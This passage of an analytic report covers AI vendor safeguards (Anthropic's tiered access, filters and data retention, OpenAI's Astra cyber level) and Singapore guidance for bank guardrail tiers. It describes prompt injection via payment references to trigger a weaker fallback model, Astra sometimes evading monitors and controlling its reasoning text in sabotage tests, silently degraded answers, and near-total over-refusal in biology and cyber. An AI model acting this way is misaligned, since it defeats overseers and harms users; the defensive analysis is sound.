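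The bank would probably want Defense Access for its security staff and Red Team Access for employees who attack its own systems. For Red Team Access, it would have to describe the team, show evidence of its skill, and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. It would also have to attest to background checks and company-controlled devices. Testing the systems that move money between banks could require Specialized Access, for which Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

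Anthropic counts every administrator towards the limit on users. If the bank exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it complies again. The rule is strict, but it stops access meant for a few testers from spreading through a company unnoticed.

### What happens to a flagged request

In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to an Opus model and the user gets a notice. The standard API, which the bank's software would use to call the model, has no automatic fallback. It returns a refusal with a category, and the developer can either write code to retry the request on another model or have Anthropic's servers retry it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged cyber requests now usually go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5.

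A fallback is usually better than a refusal for someone writing an essay, but for an agent like system C, it changes the model in the middle of a task. Anthropic reports that the model behind Fable 5.1 was its most robust so far on an outside test of prompt injection, so the fallback model, Opus 4.8, is presumably easier to hijack. A fraudster might fill a payment reference with hacking terms to trigger the fallback, then add instructions for Opus 4.8. The bank should leave fallback off for C's payments and let the task fail, or test C just as thoroughly with Opus 4.8.

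Fable also has two filters unrelated to weapons or hacking. One detects distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. The other covers frontier AI development, such as building systems to train the largest models.

At launch, the filter on AI development worked differently from the others. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 degraded its answers about building cutting-edge AI, and The Context (2026) notes that the model's documentation described some of these safeguards as deliberately invisible to users. On June 11, two days after the launch, Anthropic changed the documentation to describe an ordinary fallback to Opus. This was a clear improvement, because a researcher who knows about a fallback can use another tool, while one who gets a worse answer without knowing it may build on that answer.

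### Data retention

Anthropic also began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models of similar ability, even for business customers and on other companies' clouds. It promised not to train models on this data, to log all employee access to it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. The purpose was to find attacks that a check on a single exchange can miss, such as a harmful task split into many innocent requests.

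For a bank, this means its clients' financial details may be stored on another company's servers for a month. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer stores the data in its own cloud, automated monitoring runs there, and by default the customer's own staff do any human review. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with no data retention.

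The interim exemption is hard to reconcile with the original argument. In June, Anthropic treated stored data as necessary for detecting attacks spread across many requests. By September, it had exempted some customers from storage before the replacement was available. The classifiers still check those customers' requests, and large established companies may be less likely to attack anyone. But someone who steals an employee's account at such a company will probably face less monitoring than an ordinary subscriber.

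### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic narrowed the filters in steps.

| Version | Cybersecurity | Biology | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 9 | Broad block on offensive work, with a wide safety margin | Most requests go to Opus | 30 days for everyone |
| Fable 5, from August 7 | No change announced with the biology update | Health and school questions allowed; virology, toxicology and molecular design go to Opus | 30 days |
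| Fable 5.1, September | Finding flaws in source code allowed; exploits, break-in tests and flaws in compiled programs go to Opus | Professional research still goes to Opus | 30 days, or none for eligible customers |
| Fable 5.2, November | Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8 | Flagged requests go to Opus 5 | 30 days by default, with the same exception |

The distinction between source code and compiled programs is meant to separate defenders from attackers without asking who they are. A company's own engineers normally have the source, while people who have only the compiled program, the version a computer runs, are often outsiders. The distinction works less well for open-source software, because attackers can download the source too. Anthropic accepts that risk, having argued that defenders gain more than attackers from finding flaws.

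With Fable 5.1, Anthropic told users of its coding tool to expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber filters. The same announcement also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but some of the drop came from allowing a task that the policy used to forbid. The 60% therefore only partly reflects how much better the filters have become at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

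With Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic still separates a public configuration from a vetted one. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations that need Mythos to the cyber and life sciences programmes, both recently expanded. Mythos 5.2 is available at all three levels of cyber access, so by November the Mythos name no longer referred to a single set of permissions.

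### What the filters cost users

Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's filters triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That average doesn't show which users are affected. If biologists accounted for 4% of sessions, and the filters triggered in all of theirs and nobody else's, the average would be only 4%, but the biologists would gain almost nothing from the new model. Anthropic acknowledged that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It said that even after the August update, the model wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

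Independent testers ran into the same problem. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* collects their results. Vals AI, a company that tests models, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. It published one set of scores in which Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and another in which every refusal counted as a failure. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* gives both:

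| Test | Opus answers refused questions | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals AI's overall index | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 93.2% | 55.6% |

The first column shows roughly what a scientist gets when using the app, and the second shows what a scientist gets when their software has no fallback. Neither measures what the model itself can do, which only people with access to Mythos could test.

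Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, which tests long tasks. The switch to Opus appeared in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so a tester who didn't search the logs could have credited Fable with Opus's work. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because the retention rule would have put its secret questions on Anthropic's servers.

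The safeguards also somewhat reduce performance for people who work in neither biology nor security. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, an agentic coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on, compared with 60.9% for Mythos 5.1.

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends Fable's wide filters by arguing that without them Anthropic would have kept the model from the public, and everyone would have used Opus all the time instead of 5% of the time. This is a good defence of the launch, because biologists could still use Opus on its old terms and so lost little, while other users got a better model weeks or months earlier. It is a weaker defence of leaving the filters wide afterwards, since the 85% cut in biology fallbacks within two months shows how much room there was to narrow them.

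### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High and a Critical level for cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, and it also rated GPT-5.6 Sol High.

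In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. This is a sensible way to use a threshold, because a model may be able to do harm for weeks before anyone finishes testing it.

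By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. In expert tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI also held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra and restarted the main one only after putting new security requirements in place.

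Astra has several layers of protection:

- **Refusal training.** In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- **Classifiers.** These include probes, and OpenAI has improved the classifiers' ability to connect evidence from separate conversations.
- **Stricter treatment of suspicious accounts.** For accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, the model refuses a wider range of dual-use requests.
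- **Monitoring of the model's own actions.** Classifiers check Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and can stop it if it seems to exceed its authority.
- **Later investigation.** OpenAI also looks for abuse after the event and acts against the people responsible.

The refusal figure shows why one layer isn't enough. If 8.5% of jailbreak attempts get past the model's training and the classifiers catch 95% of those, about 0.4% succeed. This assumes the two layers fail independently. A disguise that gets past the model may well get past a classifier too, so the true figure could be much higher.

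OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage, and that it was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. It also reports that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. Monitors are therefore most useful for catching mistakes that a model isn't trying to hide.

The monitor can also interrupt legitimate work. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. Through the API, the task stops. If the bank built system C on Astra, a task could stop after C had sent a payment but before it had recorded the bill as paid. C would have to check the payment server before trying again, or the customer might pay twice.

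OpenAI released Astra to the public on September 3 but limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It plans to give a wider group access through Daybreak Blue, one of its tiers for approved defenders. Anthropic has a similar arrangement, although in the same week OpenAI rated Astra Critical and Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two tiers. The models may differ, or the companies may set their thresholds differently, so a customer learns more from what the public version blocks than from the name of the level.

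Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework ties each level to security against theft of the model's weights and to limits on how the company deploys the model. That version also added a level for harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. As at the other two companies, employees of the company that wants to release the model decide whether it has reached a level.

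### Open-weight models

Almost everything described so far depends on the developer running the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them. An outside filter is a separate program, so a user can leave it out. The developer also can't store the user's prompts, send a request to a weaker model or suspend an account. Refusal training comes with the weights, but a user can train the model further until it stops refusing.

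The developer of such a model therefore has to apply most of the safeguards that a capability threshold requires before publication. It can keep dangerous material out of the training data, test whether further training brings the ability back, and decide not to publish the weights if it does. It can't copy Anthropic's approach to biology, which was to launch with a very wide filter and adjust it later. It also can't withdraw the model the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, because people will already have copies.

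Open-weight models also limit what filters on closed models can achieve. If a downloadable model can write the same exploit as Fable, blocking Fable protects nobody from an attacker who knows about the other model. Anthropic's cyber policy partly accounts for this by considering which flaws other models can find. Anthropic reproduced the Amazon researchers' exploit demonstration with models including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. As models outside its control improve, Anthropic has less reason to block the same work on its own.

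The filters on closed models mainly delay attacks until open-weight models catch up. If open-weight models are a year behind, the delay will leave attackers with fewer targets only if software companies spend that year fixing the flaws that Mythos finds.

Distillation could shorten that time, and Anthropic gives this as its reason for trying to prevent it. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of the model's reasoning. Such edits are a known way to extract that reasoning for training. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its model, but the safety argument is sound either way.

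If the bank ran an open-weight model on its own servers, it would send no customer data to a developer and could attach probes to the model, but it would have to supply every filter itself. If it rented the same model from a hosting company, it should ask which filters the host runs and test them, because the host doesn't have to use the ones the developer recommends.

### Vetted access

The cost rule for thresholds supports trusted access programmes. Suppose that one in 1,000 members of the public who ask for help with an exploit is a criminal, but only one in 100,000 vetted testers is. Suppose also that a certain request is ten times as common among criminals as among honest users. The chance that it comes from a criminal is then about 1% for the public and 0.01% for vetted testers. If wrongly blocking the request costs $50 and wrongly answering it costs $50,000, the developer should block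 it whenever that chance is above about 0.1%. It should therefore refuse the request from members of the public but answer the same request from vetted testers.

The argument fails if criminals get into the vetted group. If they took over one in 1,000 vetted accounts, the two groups would be equally risky. This is why Anthropic asks for secure logins as well as proof of identity, and why, from December 15, 2026, Defense Access will require logins that resist phishing. However, organisations only have to attest that they have these controls. An attestation makes it easier to remove a careless company after an incident, but it may not prevent one.

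Identity checks also keep out some honest people. An individual who applies for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, which is awkward for a security researcher who publishes under a pseudonym. Individuals can't get Red Team Access. A small testing firm without an established credential must have existed for a year, employ at least two certified testers and show recent work. Each rule is a reasonable test of competence, but together they favour established firms. The Context objects that such programmes make people seek admission to use the best security tools.

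Access can also depend on a user's country. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, only a set of US organisations could use it, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to include others in the US and abroad. In the meantime, a European power company would have had to defend itself with a weaker model against the same attackers that American companies face.

Another objection is that private companies now decide which research may use the strongest models. Anthropic's filter on AI development is the most doubtful case. Anthropic argues that faster progress at other companies could produce dangerous systems with weaker protection. But it competes with those companies, and it labels the filters "competitive use safeguards" in a heading in its documentation. Outsiders cannot tell whether safety or commercial interest determined what the filters block.

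Security software presents a similar conflict. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan code and suggest repairs, to all its Enterprise customers. A rival needs Anthropic's approval for each product it wants to build on the cyber programme, and its customers can't prompt the model directly. Preferring products that return only repairs makes sense for safety, because they give an attacker less to work with, but it would be better if someone other than a competitor decided which products qualified.

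These objections are reasons to improve vetted access rather than abandon it. Without it, a developer would have to let everyone use its models to write exploits or block the people who test the security of power grids and hospitals. Anthropic publishes its requirements and aims to answer applications for Defense Access within two days. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic will judge the new application too. It can also withdraw access at its discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An outside body that heard appeals would help, especially for researchers whose work could embarrass the developer or compete with it. For biology and cybersecurity, that body could also check whether refusals mainly affect small firms and foreign applicants. The filter on AI development needs a stronger justification than the others, because the developer benefits directly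 when that filter blocks a legitimate request.

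## Configuring and testing guardrails tier by tier

The developer's filters cover subjects like weapons and hacking. But the developer doesn't know which questions system B may answer or which of system C's payments are unusual, so the bank has to choose those settings itself. Singapore's regulators and banks have published detailed guidance on this, which banks elsewhere could also use.

### How far the guidance goes

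In October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on managing AI risk. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), they apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, and firms can tailor their approach to their own risks. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives October 2027 as the start date for oversight and risk management systems, and October 2028 for controls over a system's life cycle. Institutions are also accountable for AI that other companies supply, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). The bank therefore can't pass responsibility for B's bad advice to the company that built the model.

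Under the draft guidelines, controls should be proportionate to the assessed risk, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The bank can conclude from this principle that C needs stronger controls than A, but it can't work out a threshold for either.

The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025) comes closer to specifying actual settings. Ten banks contributed to it, drawing on more than thirty uses of generative AI. The handbook uses "guardrail" broadly, to cover nine groups of measures, including staff training, prompt design and filters. A bank first assigns each use a risk tier, then chooses measures to match. A few inexpensive measures can often be enough for simple internal uses, while a complex, risky or client-facing use may need all nine groups.

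The handbook makes a few specific suggestions. For a system that summarises documents, it recommends a temperature of 0, which makes the model choose its most likely next token every time. It also suggests measuring how similar each summary is in meaning to its source and regenerating irrelevant ones. On system A, this would catch a summary of the wrong complaint. It might not catch a summary that calls a non-refundable fee refundable, because the two texts are almost identical. The handbook is less specific about toxic language, recommending "low thresholds" without giving a number.

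In its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) rejects a universal pass mark because a medical diagnosis app has to be more accurate than a general enquiry chatbot. It wants each organisation to set its own thresholds before testing. For severe harms, it recommends "hard-gates", which allow no failures on the test set. Where no absolute threshold is obvious, an organisation can compare the system with a person doing the same job, a similar product, the underlying model or the previous version.

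IMDA's example is Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies. It has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe responses. If an agency ran every prompt once, a chatbot could pass with 80 unsafe responses, all on one subject. Litmus therefore also requires an investigation after a single failure on the most serious subjects, whatever the overall score.

IMDA aligned its kit with the generative AI profile from NIST, the US standards agency. The profile supplements NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which doesn't prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. The bank would have to choose its own thresholds under that framework too.

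Guidance for agents is less settled, so for now the bank has the least help with C, its riskiest system. IMDA's kit covers applications that generate text and leaves agents mostly to future work. It refers readers to a separate 2026 framework on human accountability for agents, and to another that lists technical controls for the risks of each capability. MAS has been working with the industry on safeguards for agents (Lim, 2026, *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*). Agents could face more checks before they carry out a task (CNA, 2026, *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services*). MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance would be useful (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*).

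### Settings for the three systems

In the table below, italics mark measures that the handbook or the starter kit describes. Entries in plain type, including all the percentages, are illustrative.

| Setting | A: drafting assistant (Tier 1) | B: public chatbot (Tier 2) | C: payment agent (Tier 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | *Abusive language*; card numbers in drafts | *Abusive language; answers that don't match the product documents*; investment advice; signs of distress | B's filters, plus prompt injection in tool results and a check on every payment |
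| Topic restrictions | A few forbidden uses, such as ranking job applicants | *Only the bank's products and services* | *Only the customer's own accounts and payments* |
| Thresholds | Warn above 2.5% | Block above 1% | Call the customer above 0.1%; block above 95% |
| Action on a flag | *Add a warning or mask the text* | *Decline to answer, or pass the visitor to a person* | Hold the payment until the customer confirms it |
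| When a filter fails | Continue, log the gap and tell the employee | Show a fixed message with a phone number | Stop payments; *staff handle urgent ones by hand* |
| Limits on tool use | Reads files that the employee selects; sends nothing | Searches the product documents | $5,000 a day per customer; *an employee approves* payments to new payees |
| Tests before launch | 300 permitted and 300 forbidden messages; *red team* for half a day | Misses under 5% of requests for advice and blocks under 1% of permitted messages; *no failures on self-harm*; *red team* for five days | B's tests, plus simulated sessions with attacks in tool results, and outside testers |
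| Who may approve a change | The manager who owns the system | The owner and a risk officer outside the project | The owner, the risk officer and the head of payment security |

**Filters and topics.** A has no filter for wrong facts because the employee who asked for the letter usually knows the case and reads the draft. It does filter card numbers, because the employee could easily miss one in a long document and a pattern that finds them takes almost no resources to run. B's visitors can't check its answers, so the bank checks them against the product documents. C also needs a filter for prompt injection because it reads payment references. A's job is too broad for a list of permitted topics, unlike B's and C's.

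**Thresholds and actions.** The percentages are probabilities that a message is forbidden or a payment fraudulent, so the bank must first find which classifier scores correspond to them. B's and C's thresholds follow from the costs used earlier. For A, suppose a warning takes 50 cents' worth of an employee's attention and prevents a bad draft that would cost $20. A warning is then worthwhile when the probability of a bad draft is above 0.50 / 20, or 2.5%. Although a bad draft costs far less than bad investment advice, this threshold is only 2.5 times B's 1%, because a needless warning also costs much less than a needless refusal.

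**Failures.** Each setting depends on how much harm an unchecked request could do, so A can continue while C stops payments. The handbook recommends contingency plans such as manual processing or a backup model. A backup model is suitable for C only if the bank has already tested C's guardrails with it.

**Tool limits.** An employee sends A's letters, so A doesn't need a tool for sending them. B needs only a tool for finding product information. C must make payments to do its job, so the bank limits their size and requires approval where a mistake is most likely to be expensive.

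If writing and labelling a test message costs $2, a set of 3,000 costs $6,000, as much as 300 bad drafts from A. A smaller test makes more sense for A, but it still needs a short red-team exercise because a customer could hide instructions in a complaint that an employee asks A to summarise. Anyone with a web browser can attack B. Attackers can make money from a successful attack on C, which justifies the cost of outside testers.

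**Approvals.** A's mistakes mostly waste the time of the department that owns it, so its manager has good reason to be careful. Customers suffer much of the harm when B or C fails, while the project team hears every complaint about a filter that blocks too much. Someone outside the team should therefore approve any loosening of B's or C's guardrails. Tightening a setting or stopping a system in an emergency shouldn't need that approval. Anyone on duty should be able to stop C's payments at once, but only its three approvers should be able to restart them.

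These controls can also cost so much that a system isn't worth running. The Association of Banks in Singapore advises against any use that a bank can't afford to run responsibly. If C saves $10,000 a month and its approvals and phone calls cost $12,000, the bank should give up automated payments and keep the approvals until it shuts C down.

### Requirements at every tier

Some low-cost requirements apply at every tier. The handbook recommends keeping an inventory of every AI use, with its data sources and purpose, and training the people who run and use the systems. The inventory is needed because the bank can't assign a tier to a tool it doesn't know a department is using. Each inventory entry should also name the system's owner and record the guardrail version, settings and date of the last test.

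At every tier, the bank should test the whole application. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) notes that system prompts, document searches and guardrails all affect an application's safety, while most safety testing covers only the underlying model. The bank should also check at every tier that no request can bypass the filter, because a bypass on A takes no more effort to find than one on C, even if it may do less damage.

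IMDA's rule that thresholds be set before testing should also apply to tier A. IMDA lets an organisation relax a threshold after testing if it has a good reason, such as another safeguard later in the process. This is reasonable, but someone outside the team should decide whether that safeguard exists and catches the same errors.

Hard-gates also apply at every tier, because illegal content is as unacceptable in a draft as on a website. IMDA recommends fixing known failures and retesting until none remain. The bank should use new messages for the final test. IMDA acknowledges that an app that passes may still produce illegal content in unusual cases.

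Comparing each version only with the one before can hide a slow decline. Suppose each of ten updates raises B's miss rate by 0.3 percentage points, too little for the bank's tests to detect. The rate would rise from 3% to 6%, above the 5% limit. The bank should therefore also compare every new version with the results from the original launch.

### Approval and limits for payments

C already has a very low threshold for calling customers. Lowering it further would produce more calls but do little against a fraudster who has learned to make a payment look ordinary, because the classifier, with the information it has, gives that payment the same score as thousands of honest ones.

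An employee who phones the customer can get new information. The daily payment limit caps the loss even if the fraudster evades the classifier and deceives both the customer and the employee. A higher tier may therefore need other kinds of control as well as stricter settings. For the riskiest uses, the handbook suggests expensive measures such as fine-tuning the model, but the bank should put the limit in place first, because it costs far less and doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

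Under the handbook, the amount of human review also varies with risk. Occasional checks may be enough for a system that directs people to forms, while approving reimbursements may need comprehensive review. According to the handbook, a person might check every output in some high-risk applications, either in real time or afterwards. C's payments need this check in real time.

If C writes the summary that the employee reads on the approval screen, an attacker who controls C can make it describe a payment to a stranger as an electricity bill. The payment server should instead fill in the payee, account number and amount from the instruction it is about to carry out, and reject the payment if any of these changes after approval.

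Employees make mistakes too, and these are hard to notice when fraud is rare. Suppose one in 1,000 payments to new payees is fraudulent. An employee who approves all of them without reading is right 99.9% of the time. The handbook recommends training reviewers and recording their decisions, but this employee's records would look excellent. The bank should add some invented fraudulent payments to the queue and set the server never to send them. If staff approve five out of 20, the bank knows the approval step misses a substantial share of fraud, even though 20 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

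### When the chatbot can change addresses

A year after B's launch, its team wants to let customers update their postal address in the chat. Updating an address doesn't move money, but a fraudster who changes one can have a replacement card sent there. The new tool lets B change an account without an employee's approval, so B moves from Tier 2 to Tier 3.

The first call from B to the customer database fails because the database accepts changes only from systems in the top tier, so the team has to ask for a new assessment. The risk officer asks whether B needs the tool, since C can already change account details and could take over the conversation. The bank could also keep B in Tier 2 by having it fill in a form for an employee to approve. At 200 changes a week and three minutes each, that would take ten hours of staff time a week. Suppose the bank finds these options too slow or awkward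 for customers and goes ahead with the tool.

It then divides B into two configurations. Anonymous visitors keep the Tier 2 chatbot, which has no access to the tool. Customers who log in get the Tier 3 version. This way, the bank doesn't have to put every question about mortgage rates through the stricter checks, but it has to test that anonymous visitors can't reach the Tier 3 version.

The most important new control is in the database. It takes the customer's identity from the login and ignores any customer number that the model writes, so B can't change another customer's address even if someone manipulates B. The customer also has to confirm the new address on a screen that ordinary software produces, then enter a code sent to the phone number already on file.

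The bank can send a code for every change instead of using a risk score to decide who gets one. If a code costs 10 cents and a fraudulent change costs $2,000 on average, sending one is worthwhile whenever the chance of fraud is above one in 20,000. This assumes that the code stops the fraud, but some customers will read their codes out to a convincing caller. The bank therefore also refuses to post a new card to a changed address for two weeks unless an employee has spoken to the customer. The card system enforces this rule, so it also applies if the fraudster changes the address through B and orders the card through C.

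Next, the team writes new test messages. Many of the likely mistakes don't involve an attacker:

| Customer's message | What B should do |
|---|---|
| "I've moved to 12 Mill Lane, please update my address." | Show the new address for confirmation |
| "How do I change my address?" | Explain how, and change nothing |
| "I'm moving to 12 Mill Lane in June." | Ask whether the customer wants to schedule a change |
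| "My mother has moved to 12 Mill Lane." | Change nothing on the customer's account |

Red-team members also try to change another customer's address, skip the confirmation screen and reuse an old code. These attempts should all fail. The testers then disable the filter mid-conversation and check that B stops changing addresses but can still give out the bank's phone number.

The team also has to repeat B's old tests, because B's prompt now includes a description of the tool, which can affect its replies on other subjects. Suppose the address tests go well, but B now gives investment advice in response to 7% of the requests for it, up from 4%. Perhaps the model phrases its advice differently and the output filter recognises less of it. B fails the 5% criterion even though nobody changed that filter. The team stops the release, retrains the filter and tests it again on messages it had held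 back. IMDA suggests that an organisation with limited resources can run the full test set once, then repeat only a smaller part, such as the prompts that produced borderline answers.

When B passes, the three Tier 3 approvers sign off on the exact versions of the model, prompt, filters and tool that the team tested. The bank first offers the tool to 2% of customers who log in. It can switch off the tool without taking the chatbot offline, and it counts how many customers reverse a change within a month. A sudden rise in reversals could mean fraud or a badly designed screen, and the bank would pause the tool in either case. If the supplier later updates the model, the bank has to repeat the tests and approvals, because under the MAS guidelines it remains accountable for AI that others provide.

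### What organisations do in practice

Much of the public evidence on whether organisations work this way comes from case studies, which can't show how common the practice is. MAS reviewed how key banks used AI in 2024. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners, MAS proposed a 12-month transition period because it recognised that risk management was more mature at some financial institutions than at others. The final guidelines give institutions two years for the life-cycle controls, which suggests that MAS expects many of them still have considerable work to do.

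Some organisations do test complete applications. More than 30 companies took part in the testing that informed IMDA's kit. AI Verify Foundation's case study *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes tests of AskMax, Changi Airport Group's chatbot. PRISM Eval, an outside company from Paris, used a program that wrote attack prompts, refined them in response to the chatbot's answers and had a language model score the results. B needs this kind of adaptive test. Goh and colleagues also used their testing framework on several applications in their own organisation.

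These examples show that such testing is feasible, but companies that join a testing programme probably test more than most. The banks' handbook is based on uses that its contributors had already introduced, but it describes what banks should do and doesn't measure how often they do it. The gaps that Brookings found in US agencies' published risk information don't prove that the measures themselves are missing.

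An audit could provide better evidence at a modest cost. The auditor would choose 50 systems at random from a bank's inventory and compare each one's live settings with those in its last test report. The auditor would then send each system a forbidden request through the route that customers or employees use. The results would show how many systems still run the configuration that the bank tested, and whether top-tier systems do better than the rest.
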